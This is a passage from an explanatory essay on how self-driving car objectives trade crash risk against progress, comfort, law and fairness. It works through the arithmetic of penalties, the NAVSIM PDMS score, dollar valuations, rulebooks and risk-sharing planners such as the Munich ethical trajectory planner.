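Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties low. An untrained policy crashes constantly. If it crashes every kilometre and each crash subtracts 75,000 points, then at its current skill level it scores best by staying parked. Training may therefore lead it to stop driving, and it would never gather the experience it needs to improve.

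Knox and colleagues reply that a fixed low penalty does not solve the problem, because the penalty that suits learning depends on how well the policy currently drives. A penalty low enough to keep an unskilled policy driving becomes too weak once the policy has some skill. They would rather set the true objective at the risk tolerance people want, and use a lower penalty only as a temporary training aid. The trainer starts with a small penalty and raises it to its true value as the policy improves.

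With the toy objective, a car that crashes every 20 km scores higher by driving than by parking as long as the penalty is below 20. Training could start with a penalty of 10 and raise it as the distance between crashes grows, keeping it below that distance in km. The last stage uses the full penalty, so the lower penalties earlier in training do not change which policy is best. Training could also start from a policy that already drives competently, such as one trained to imitate people, so that driving scores higher than parking from the start.

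This answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test either remedy and list a demonstration as future work.

A large penalty may also fail to reach the learning algorithm. Some training code clips rewards, forcing each one into a fixed range to keep learning stable. Knox warns about this using the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. If the code clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the reward for a collision becomes −1. With a parked car at 0, the indifference point is then 0.5, so a policy that crashes on every second trip scores as well as staying parked. The evaluator should therefore run the tests on the rewards that the algorithm receives, which may differ from those in the design document.

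### The crash risk that PDMS accepts

The same arithmetic works on PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark score. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define its subscores closely enough to work out what a stationary car earns. Suppose the car starts at rest and stays there for the four seconds of the scene. It hits nothing and stays on the road, so both gates are 1. Time-to-collision is 1 as long as nobody drives into the car, because projecting it forward at zero speed leaves it where it is. Comfort is 1 as well. Progress is 0, provided that the reference planner could have moved at least 5 metres; below that distance, the score disregards low progress. The total is

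PDMS = 1 × 1 × (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.583

Setting off scores 1 if the trip goes perfectly and 0 if the car collides with a person or vehicle. Setting off and standing still have equal expected scores when the chance of a perfect trip is 0.583, so a planner that maximised the expected score would set off rather than stand still even with a crash chance of up to about 42%. If full progress in the scene means 40 metres, this is one crash every 76 metres, which is worse than the rate for the junction reward.

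*NAVSIM* filters out scenes in which a car can score above 0.8 just by holding its speed and heading. A waiting car that could move forward but keeps waiting scores 0.583, so the benchmark still includes these scenes.

Under this objective, smaller gains in progress also justify large risks. A car that makes 0.8 of the possible progress without fault scores 0.917, so raising progress to 1 improves the expected score even with a crash chance of up to about 8%. If the car is stuck behind a cyclist and making half the possible progress, it scores (2.5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.792. Overtaking safely would score 1, so overtaking has the higher expected score unless the chance of hitting the cyclist exceeds 21%.

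The acceptable crash rate is even higher for static objects, because hitting one only halves the score. Driving scores better on average than standing still as long as the chance of hitting a traffic cone is below 83%, or below 59% if the car also loses its time-to-collision points in the collision.

The acceptable risk depends on the weights. In the choice between standing still and a perfect drive, the accepted crash chance equals progress's share of the total weight, which here is 5/12, or about 42%. Equal weights would lower it to 33%, but switching to them did not change the top of the NAVSIM challenge ranking, so a stable ranking is not evidence that the accepted risk is stable. The 6/4/2 weights that Zhu and colleagues report for Qwen-Drive would raise the accepted chance to 50%, although Qwen-Drive is also rewarded for staying near the recorded human trajectory, which may keep it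 from taking that much risk.

Several other scores do worse, because they give a parked car the lowest possible mark. The Bench2Drive driving score gives a parked car 0 and a car that hits another vehicle halfway through its route 50 × 0.60 = 30, so it fails the pair test outright. BehaviorBench gives both drives 0, as does nuPlan's closed-loop score, from which PDMS is derived. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) explain in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the nuPlan score is 0 for any drive that makes less than 20% of the human expert's progress. When a crash and a parked car both score 0, driving has a higher expected score than staying parked if there is any chance of arriving, however likely a crash is.

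Dauner and colleagues left that progress rule out of their planner's scoring, which later became PDMS, because a planner on the road has no data on how far an expert would have driven. This is why a stationary car scores 0.583 under PDMS instead of 0. The omission made the score more cautious, but their reason for it was practical.

Changing only the weights could make PDMS as strict as human driving, but progress would then count for almost nothing. To match one crash per 75,000 km in 40-metre scenes, progress could have only about one part in 1.9 million of the total weight. With the present weights, a crash would have to score about −780,000 instead of 0.

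### From leaderboard to reward

Nobody appears to have chosen 42% as an acceptable crash risk. NAVSIM runs each plan once against recorded traffic, so the plan either collides or does not. A colliding plan scores 0, which puts it at the bottom for that scene without anyone having to specify how much worse a crash is than a slow start.

Averaging over scenes already trades crashes against progress. A planner that makes full progress but crashes in 8% of scenes averages 0.92, narrowly ahead of one that makes 0.8 of the possible progress and never crashes. Someone reading a leaderboard can check the collision subscore and reject the first planner, but a training algorithm that receives only the total has no way to do this.

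Training also applies the score to uncertain outcomes. The planner has to choose a plan from a view of the street at one moment, before it is clear whether the cyclist ahead will swerve. Scenes with similar inputs can end differently, and training favours the plan with the best average score across them. For planners that learn from PDMS as their reward, such as ReCogDrive and NoRD in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, the score therefore works as a utility under risk, whatever its designers intended.

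Planners that use the formula to choose among candidate trajectories face the same trade-off. *Driving on Registers* (2026) gives a version that raises each gate score to a chosen power, then multiplies the results by the weighted average of the other scores. For PDMS, the power on the collision gate is 1. If the gate's value is the predicted chance of avoiding a collision, the arithmetic above applies, and the planner would accept a 7% crash risk to gain the last fifth of progress. Raising the gate to the power of 10 would cut the highest risk it accepts from 8.3% to 0.9%. This is a large improvement for a small change, but one crash in 115 such choices is still far too many.

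Dauner and colleagues' planner, which is behind PDMS, scored 15 proposed trajectories and picked the best, but made an emergency stop instead if its forecast showed that trajectory colliding within two seconds. The emergency stop was not part of the score, so a developer who uses the formula as a training reward does not get that safeguard.

This doesn't prove that planners trained on PDMS take such risks. In many scenes a car can make full progress without added danger, and when two plans make the same progress, the safer one always scores higher. The concern is with scenes where more progress requires more risk, such as pulling out at a busy junction or passing a cyclist on a narrow road.

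### What a pass leaves open

A failed pair shows that an objective is flawed, but not how seriously. Knox and colleagues suggest judging severity by how strongly people prefer one drive to the other, so ranking a crash above a parked car is a serious error and misranking two slightly different braking styles is a minor one. The indifference point gives a number, but the resulting harm depends on how often the car faces the choice being tested. If a service's cars never have to choose between waiting and taking a risk, a 42% tolerance does no harm.

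An objective can pass these tests and still have other flaws. With a penalty of 75,000, the toy objective ranks the crash correctly and implies an acceptable crash rate equal to a sober teenager's, but it still wouldn't penalize the car for running a red light without crashing. Each pair tests only the outcomes that differ between its two drives, so an evaluator needs more pairs to test other outcomes.

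Counting crashes also treats a dented bumper and a dead pedestrian alike. An objective can accept a reasonable number of kilometres per crash while giving both the same penalty. Distinguishing them requires a separate weight for each kind of harm.

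## Setting exchange rates between safety, time, comfort and law

An objective that passes the tests for gross errors still contains finer judgements, such as how many minutes of delay a small reduction in risk is worth. Knox and colleagues asked the designers of the rewards in their survey how they had made such judgements. They received descriptions of the process for eight papers, and in all eight the designers had adjusted the reward by trial and error. The exchange rates were by-products of this tuning, so an evaluator usually has to work them out from the formula.

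### Reading the rates off a formula

When an objective adds up weighted attributes, the exchange rate between two of them is the ratio of their weights, converted into real units. For example, the reward for junctions with a blocked view subtracts about 10 points for a crash and 0.01 for each fifth of a second, so a crash lowers the reward as much as about 1,000 time steps, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds, of waiting.

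In PDMS, comfort has a weight of 2 and progress a weight of 5, so exceeding the comfort limits lowers the score as much as losing two-fifths of the possible progress. If full progress in a scene is 40 metres, a plan scores higher by braking or swerving beyond those limits whenever this takes the car more than 16 metres further.

Objectives that multiply their terms have no fixed exchange rate between them. On a completed Bench2Drive route, the first red light that the car runs lowers its score by 30 points, but the second lowers it by only 21, because each removes 30% of the remaining score. The worse the car has already driven, the fewer points it loses for breaking the law again. The factors also produce odd rankings. A car that runs two red lights without hitting anyone scores 100 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 49, while a car that hits a pedestrian and commits no other infraction scores 50.

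With any formula, the evaluator can worsen one attribute slightly and calculate how much another must improve to restore the score. If the formula isn't a plain sum, the evaluator needs to repeat the calculation for several kinds of drive.

### Pricing everything in dollars

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add them up without inventing weights. They knew of no driving objective built this way, but they found official prices for more outcomes than they had expected.

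The most important price is the *value of a statistical life*. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) defines it as the total people would pay for risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, the value is $14.2 million. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) gives $14.2 million as the current figure, for 2025, up from $11.6 million for 2020.

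Officials price injuries as fractions of this value. The *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) from FMCSA, the US agency for truck and bus safety, uses 0.003 for a minor injury, 0.105 for a serious one and 0.593 for a critical one. At the current value, a serious injury comes to about $1.5 million, not counting medical bills, lost work and damage.

USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) values time at $21.80 per person per hour and a statistical life at $13.7 million, both in the same year's prices. At these values, preventing one death is worth about 628,000 hours, or 72 years, of one person's time. A planner that used them would delay one passenger by a minute if this lowered the chance of a death by more than 1 in 38 million.

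These figures can be used to convert the toy objective's crash penalty of 50 points into dollars. Suppose the passenger would otherwise walk the 10 km at 5 km/h, which takes two hours, while the car takes 20 minutes. The ride saves 100 minutes, worth $36.33, or $3.63 per kilometre. This is a fairly high estimate, since many passengers could cycle or take a bus. Each kilometre of progress earns 1 point, so the penalty is worth about $182 per crash.

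The official cost of a crash depends on its severity. For large trucks, FMCSA puts it at $49,398 if nobody is injured, $326,810 if someone is injured and $15,230,414 if someone dies. Suppose that of 1,000 crashes, 700 injure nobody, 294 cause injuries and 6 are fatal. The expected cost is

0.7 × 49,398 + 0.294 × 326,810 + 0.006 × 15,230,414 ≈ $222,000

This is about 1,200 times the dollar value implied by the toy objective's crash penalty. Car crashes probably cost less than truck crashes, but even if every crash were the cheapest kind, the penalty would still be about 270 times too small. To match $222,000, the penalty would have to be about 61,000, which happens to be close to the 75,000 that matches a sober teenager's crash rate.

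Dollar prices do not always favour the more cautious car. Suppose one policy takes 20 minutes for a 10 km trip and crashes once per million kilometres, while another takes 24 minutes and crashes half as often. The slower policy costs its passenger an extra $1.45 in time and saves $1.11 in expected crash costs, so the faster policy has the lower total cost. A result this close depends on uncertain prices. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says analysts should test values of a statistical life from $7.9 million to $18.5 million around a central $13.2 million. The highest value would raise the expected crash cost by up to 40%, which could reverse the result. An objective that is wrong by a factor of 1,200 would still be wrong at any value in that range.

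Comfort is harder to value, but official guidance on waiting time suggests a method. Caltrans, California's transport department, notes that federal guidance counts waiting time at double the usual rate, so a minute at a stop counts as much as two minutes in a seat. A designer could value harsh braking in the same way, by finding out how many extra minutes of travel passengers would accept to avoid it.

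The law does not fit well into a system of exchange rates. If the objective treats a fine as the price of an offence, the car will speed whenever the time saved is worth more than the expected fine plus any added crash risk. Most people don't think that paying a fine makes it acceptable to break a traffic law.

An official price list can also omit a harm. In May 2025 USDOT removed its values for carbon dioxide emissions. Caltrans' comparison gives $48 a ton under California's method and $0 under the federal one, though the damage is the same. An evaluator should check whether a zero means that an outcome is harmless or only that the list has no value for it.

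### Objections to the dollar figures

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so someone on a low wage may value their life as highly as a banker does but be unable to spend as much on safety. If an operator estimated the value of safety separately for each district, the objective would reward its cars for driving more carefully in rich districts than in poor ones. The value of time has the same weakness, because USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* ties it to hourly income.

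The usual reply is to apply one value of a statistical life to everyone, and USDOT publishes a single national figure for each year. This removes the difference between districts, but the figure still depends on income. The department raises it as real incomes grow, and a company that used each country's own figure would protect people less in poorer countries.

A second objection is that the figures reflect what people would pay to reduce their own risk, but a pedestrian has not agreed to let a taxi company expose them to risk at that price. People often demand more to accept a new risk than they would pay to remove an existing one. Defenders reply that all driving imposes some risk on others, and that putting a price on that risk at least means the operator's car will take longer over a trip to reduce it. USDOT bases its figure on small risks spread over many people, and the FAA stresses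 that it values reductions in risk, not life itself.

That reply is reasonable for setting a following distance across a whole fleet. It is much weaker when a particular person is standing in front of the car and the chance of hitting them is one in five, because nobody derived the figure from choices like that. It also doesn't help people who bear the risk without ever riding in the car. USDOT (2024) cites an estimate that 10% of light-vehicle crash costs are external, meaning they fall on people other than those whose travel causes them, but a total in dollars does not show who those people are.

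### Ranking the rules

Another approach is to decide which outcomes matter more without setting exchange rates between them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. They used it on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

Each *rule* in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates some requirement, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might measure how long the car exceeds the limit. A rule about harm might measure the kinetic energy a collision transfers to human bodies, so slowing down still reduces the violation when the car cannot avoid hitting someone.

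The designer then ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares all trajectories on the top rule and keeps those with the smallest violation. If several tie, it compares them on the next rule, and so on. Mathematicians call this *lexicographic* order because dictionaries order words the same way.

A ranking can also be partial. Trajectory x is then at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with four paths for a car that meets an obstacle in its lane:

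| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose the rule against being blocked ranks highest, the lane-keeping and clearance rules rank below it with no order between them, and path length ranks last. Then b beats a because it gets past the obstacle, and c beats d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c, since each violates a middle rule that the other obeys. If the designer ranks clearance above lane keeping, c wins, and if the designer does the reverse, b wins. The researchers found the same change in a planning experiment with a stationary vehicle. The car crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked above lane keeping and passed close to the vehicle when the order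 was reversed.

The ranking is easier to debate in public than a set of weights. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, made after public discussion, should set the priorities for safety and liability instead of leaving them to engineers. Their production code had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

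A ranking can still lead to a faster collision, which its supporters might not expect. In another experiment, a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second could not stop in time when two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake and so a slower impact. When the researchers ranked at-fault collisions as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed. Under this ranking, the car would have made the same choice however large the difference in speed.

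### Why a strict ranking needs thresholds

Suppose the top rule measures the probability of injuring someone and the lowest rule measures lost progress. A parked car has a probability of 0, while even the most careful trip has a slightly higher one, perhaps 1 in 100 million. The planner therefore chooses parking on the top rule alone, without comparing progress. However well the car drives, it stays parked unless the risk of a trip falls to exactly zero. A strict ranking like this has no indifference point, because no chance of arriving safely, short of certainty, makes up for any added risk of injury.

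The remedy is to stop counting a violation once it is small enough. Censi and colleagues do this for clearance. Their rule is

violation = max(0, C₀ − gap)

where C₀ is the required sideways distance. If C₀ is 1.5 metres, a gap of 1 metre counts as a violation of 0.5, while gaps of 1.5 and 3 metres both count as 0. All paths with enough room tie on this rule, so the planner can choose between them on lower rules such as progress. A risk rule could work the same way and count only the probability above some limit.

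The threshold then acts as a crude exchange rate between safety and time. The objective justifies any delay needed to bring risk within the limit, but no delay to reduce it further. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10 million per trip. A route at nine-tenths of the limit ranks above one at a tenth of it if the first is even a second faster, because both count as zero risk. A route 1% above the limit ranks below both, even if it is half an hour faster.

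Some planners avoid the parked-car problem without an explicit threshold because they predict one future for each road user and treat it as certain. The planner then calculates zero risk for any plan that avoids every predicted path. The threshold is implicit in the prediction software, which ignores less likely movements.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning values such as C₀ from data, so that the car adapts to local driving culture. They argue that this cannot compromise safety, because the rules that protect it stay at the top of the ranking. But if local drivers habitually pass cyclists with 60 centimetres to spare, a gap of 60 centimetres will count as full compliance under a threshold learned from them. An evaluator should therefore ask for the thresholds and where they came from, as well as the ranking.

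A ranking of rules can also contain weights. Censi and colleagues let designers combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, and show that changing the weight between two such rules moves the point at which the car changes lanes before a junction. With 200 rules in a dozen groups, many of the exchange rates would be between rules in the same group.

### Hard limits with optimisation inside them

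A designer can instead forbid certain behaviour outright and let the planner maximise progress and comfort within what remains. The best-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It defines how a car must behave so that it does not cause a collision, given assumptions about what other drivers might do. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

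gap = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2B)

The following car travels at speed v and the leading car at speed w. The formula assumes that the leading car suddenly brakes at rate B. The following car takes ρ seconds to respond, may still accelerate at rate a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. If the formula gives a negative result, the required gap is 0.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The following car has a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which it accelerates at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leading car brakes at 8 m/s². The required gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres. If the designer assumes that the following car will brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap shrinks to 22 metres. The shorter gap saves the passengers time because it leaves less room for others to cut in, but it is unsafe on a wet road where the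 car can only brake at 4 m/s². The braking assumption therefore affects the trade-off between safety and delay, but someone reading the objective would not look for that trade-off there.

A hard limit also gives no guidance once every available action breaks it. For example, if another car cuts in too close, the policy needs a separate rule for recovering. Rulebooks avoid this problem because they forbid no outcome, so the car can always choose the least bad one.

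Constrained reinforcement learning applies the same idea to training. The designer limits a measured outcome, for example to one crash per million kilometres. A common type of algorithm raises the crash penalty while the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it while the policy meets the limit. If the penalty settles, its final value is the exchange rate that the limit implies, in points of reward per crash. An evaluator should ask for this number because even a limit that sounds strict may have barely reduced progress, in which case a stricter one would have reduced it only slightly more.

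### Where a weighted sum fails

Methods that use dollar prices or tuned weights usually add the terms into one score, but a weighted sum cannot represent some reasonable preferences. Knox and colleagues give the example of counting a trip as a success only if the car arrives and does not collide. Suppose a successful trip should score 1 and any other trip 0. In a weighted sum, arriving after a collision scores 0 only if arrival has zero weight, and staying parked scores 0 only if avoiding a collision has zero weight. With both weights at zero, a successful trip also scores 0.

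Sums also leave out how attributes interact. Passing a cyclist with a metre to spare may be acceptable at 20 km/h and frightening at 80 km/h. A sum with one term for the gap and another for speed penalises the narrow gap equally at both speeds. The designer can fix this by adding an attribute that combines gap and speed, but only after noticing the interaction.

A less obvious failure concerns compromises. Suppose three policies drive the same route:

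| Policy | Minutes | Harsh stops per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 10 |
| Middle | 26 | 6 |
| Gentle | 30 | 0 |

Passengers who must arrive within 27 minutes and want as few harsh stops as possible would choose the middle policy, but no weighted sum of minutes and harsh stops ranks it first. If each harsh stop counts as much as w minutes, the middle policy beats the fast one only when w is above 1.5 and beats the gentle one only when w is below 0.67. A designer who tuned the weights would see the car switch directly from the fast policy to the gentle one and might conclude that no compromise existed.

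### Postponing the choice of weights

*Multi-objective learning* keeps the attributes separate during training and produces several policies to choose from afterwards. Knox and colleagues think this may suit driving because some exchange rates change over time. If electricity prices rise, for example, the operator can give energy more weight without retraining.

One technique, *successor features*, estimates how much of each attribute a policy will accumulate from the car's current situation. Multiplying these totals by any set of weights and adding the results gives the policy's expected score under those weights. The car can then compare the policies it has learned and take the action that scores best.

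Keeping the attributes separate also shows what a choice between policies implies about the exchange rate. Of the two policies compared earlier, the 24-minute one uses $1.45 more of passenger time per trip than the 20-minute one and has one fewer crash per 200,000 trips. It is therefore the better choice for anyone who values avoiding a crash at more than about $291,000. An authority that finds this figure too abstract can still say which policy it prefers, and its answer puts a bound on its exchange rate.

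If the method's algorithm keeps only the policies that are best under some weighted sum, it discards compromises such as the middle policy in the table before anyone sees them. Somebody also has to choose a policy in the end, and Knox and colleagues point out that most of their checks apply to that choice as to any other objective.

### A trade-off that no objective contained

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency 1.2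 seconds before impact.

Uber's developers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the system held back emergency braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over. They had also capped how hard the car could brake. If it could not avoid a collision within the cap, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually instead of braking fully to soften the impact. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact, and the safety driver had been looking down at a phone.

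The delay set an exchange rate between needless braking and missed hazards by using a timer to suppress braking the system had already planned. An evaluator who read only the weights in a planner's cost function would not have found it.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the judgement behind the one-second delay. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs $100, counting the discomfort and the chance of being hit from behind, and that when the hazard is real, the delay turns a near miss into a death. At $14.2 million per death, the delay is worthwhile only if fewer than one alarm in 142,000 is real. If the safety driver catches 99 real hazards out of 100, that limit rises to about one in 1,400. The case for the delay therefore depended heavily on the driver's attention, which no term in a driving objective measures. An evaluator should ask for every timer, braking cap and confidence threshold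 between the planner and the brakes, and work out the exchange rate each implies.

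## Dividing risk and delay between passengers and people outside the car

An exchange rate between time and safety does not specify whose time or whose safety. If a car saves its passenger ten seconds by squeezing past a cyclist, the passenger gains the time and the cyclist bears most of the added danger. An objective that adds up everyone's gains and losses will favour the manoeuvre whenever the total improves. An evaluator has to calculate each person's outcomes separately to find out who is worse off.

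### Risk per person

A person's *risk* is the probability that they are in a collision multiplied by the harm they can expect from it. Engineers often rate harm from 0 (unhurt) to 1 (the worst possible injury). Suppose that in plan A, a car passes a cyclist closely, with a 10-in-a-million chance of a collision. If the expected harm is 0.9 for the cyclist and 0.1 for the passenger, their risks are 9 and 1 per million. In plan B, the car moves further out and speeds up to get back into its lane before an oncoming truck arrives. This lowers the cyclist's risk to 7 per million and raises the passenger's to 4 per million.

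| Risk per million | Passenger | Cyclist | Total | Difference | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Plan B | 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 7 |

Plan A has the lowest total. Plan B divides the risk more equally and is better for the person who is worst off.

Both choices are defensible. Plan A causes less harm overall, and someone with an equal chance of being the passenger or the cyclist would face an average risk of 5 under plan A and 5.5 under plan B. The argument for plan B is that the passenger chose the ride and benefits from it, while the cyclist gets nothing in return for the danger. An objective that contains only the total favours plan A and leaves out this argument.

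### A planner with distribution in its formula

In 2021 Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich argued that engineers should ask how a car divides risk in ordinary traffic instead of debating whom it should kill in an unavoidable crash. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) described a working planner based on this idea in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023.

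The planner generates many possible trajectories. For each one, a neural network predicts where other road users may go, which gives a probability of collision at every moment. A harm model estimates how badly each collision would injure each party. The planner multiplies the probability by the harm and takes the highest value along the trajectory as each party's risk. It uses a trajectory that exceeds a *maximum acceptable risk* only if no better one exists. Among acceptable trajectories, it picks the one with the lowest combined penalty for risk, discomfort and lack of progress. If none is acceptable, it considers only risk until one is.

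The harm model first calculates how much a collision changes each party's speed, which depends on their masses. If a 1,500 kg car and a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle collide at a relative speed of 30 km/h, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the rest of the model to US crash records, separately for people inside and outside vehicles. It outputs the probability of a serious or worse injury. They left out age and gender, and because they chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, the model counts a broken thigh the same as a death.

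Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, his doctoral thesis, gives the risk cost as

J = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − (w_B/n)·J_R

The w's are weights and n is the number of road users. J_B is their average risk, so minimising it gives the lowest total. J_E is the average difference in risk between every pair of road users. J_M, the term for the worst off, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, raised to a power γ. J_R adds up each person's risk multiplied by r, their share of responsibility for the danger, which runs from 0 to just below 1. (The preprint prints the last term as −w_B·J_B, which would cancel the first.)

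Geisslinger includes several principles because each one alone can lead to choices that most people would reject:

- The lowest total prefers a 50% chance of the worst injury for one person over a 50% chance of a moderate injury (0.6) for each of two.
- Equality prefers the worst injury for both people, for certain, over a 10% chance of a slight injury for one of them.
- Protection from the greatest harm prefers certain injuries of 0.6 and 0.5 over a 50% chance of the worst injury for each person, although the second option has the lower total risk.

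A responsibility factor, r, reduces the weight of a person's risk if they break a traffic rule. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small r regardless of their behaviour, because their vehicles' mass endangers others. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the reduction for rule-breaking will discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. They keep r below 1 so that the planner is never rewarded for increasing somebody's risk. They admit that a planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

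### Testing the formula on the two plans

If only the total and equality count, plan B scores higher when w_E is more than a tenth of w_B, so even a modest weight on equality is enough to favor it.

But the equality term depends on who else is counted. Suppose six people are standing on the pavement at practically no risk. Each of them adds 1 + 9 = 10 to the sum of differences under plan A and 4 + 7 = 11 under plan B. The sums are then 68 and 69, so the equality term now favours plan A, even though the risks to the passenger and the cyclist haven't changed. An evaluator can test any equality term this way by adding bystanders whom neither plan affects.

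An objective described as protecting the worst off may also do the opposite of what a reader expects, because its term for the worst off measures harm and ignores probability. In plan B, the cyclist's risk of 7 could be a 7-in-a-million chance of a harm of 1, with the harm more severe because the car passes faster. The greatest harm is then 1 under plan B and 0.9 under plan A, so the term favours plan A even though plan A leaves the cyclist at higher risk.

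The formula also counts each vehicle as one road user, however many people are in it, so a minibus with eight passengers has the same weight as one cyclist. If each passenger counted separately, the totals would be 8 + 9 = 17 under plan A and 32 + 7 = 39 under plan B, which would make the case for plan A much stronger. A programming convention therefore determines whether a full vehicle may put more risk on a cyclist than an empty one, which is an ethical question.

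### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated scenarios with three planners: their own, a selfish version that considered only the car's risk, and a standard planner that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic could not react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. They then compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users.

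Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner kept the car's own risk at about the selfish planner's level and substantially reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than people in vehicles because collisions injure them more severely. The harm from simulated accidents gave weaker support, since the ethical and selfish planners caused similar harm to third parties. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Many of the scenarios are deliberately difficult, so the results do not show how much risk the planner would shift in ordinary traffic.

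Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates everyone's risk using only the information available to the automated car. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has plenty of room, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. The paper's own planner therefore also estimates how uncertain others are about what the car will do next.

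They tested three settings on 683 scenarios. The egoistic setting minimised risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic setting minimised it from the perspectives of others, and the collective setting minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting reduced the risk cost for every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. The passengers lost little time. At T-junctions, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the car covered about 52 metres on average in both the egoistic and collective settings.

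The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective setting did. At T-junctions, it even brought the car slightly closer on average to the nearest road user than the egoistic setting did, so ignoring the passengers does not guarantee that people outside the car are protected.

These figures support sharing risk, but they are the planner's own estimates, not collisions or injuries, and a planner can be expected to do well on the quantity it minimises. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand. They claim that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision hurts each party, but its harm model gives the cyclist and the car different values. Their criticism of the Munich planner over what other road users know is still valid.

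Another planner, EthicAR, learned to control risk through reinforcement learning. In *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), it stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. At a junction without signals, EthicAR kept its distance, while a rival planner came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often EthicAR behaves this way.

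*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) challenged the ethics of the Munich planner more directly. Tolksdorf and colleagues summarise the objection as being that the planner uses some principles out of context and that the principles oppose each other in some scenarios. Geisslinger would agree that they conflict, since that is why he combines them, but the outcome of every conflict then depends on how much weight each principle is given.

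### Dividing delay

The same principles apply to waiting, with different results. Suppose a car with one passenger approaches a crossing where four pedestrians are waiting. Each pedestrian waits five seconds if the car goes first, and the passenger waits eight seconds if it yields. The total delay is 20 person-seconds if the car goes first and 8 if it yields, so minimising the total favours the pedestrians. But the longest individual wait is shorter if the car goes first, at five seconds rather than eight, so protecting the worst off favours the passenger.

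Judging one encounter at a time also hides how delay and risk accumulate. A pedestrian on a busy street may have to wait for dozens of cars, while each passenger meets that pedestrian once. If a cyclist meets 40 cars in an hour and each passenger meets 10 cyclists, plan B exposes the cyclist to a risk of 280 per million and each passenger to 40 per million. The cyclist's risk is less than twice the passenger's in each encounter, but seven times as high over the hour. An evaluator should therefore add up risk and delay for typical people over a day or a year, as well as for each scene.

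### What people say they want

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published the best-known survey evidence in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016). They ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved of it.

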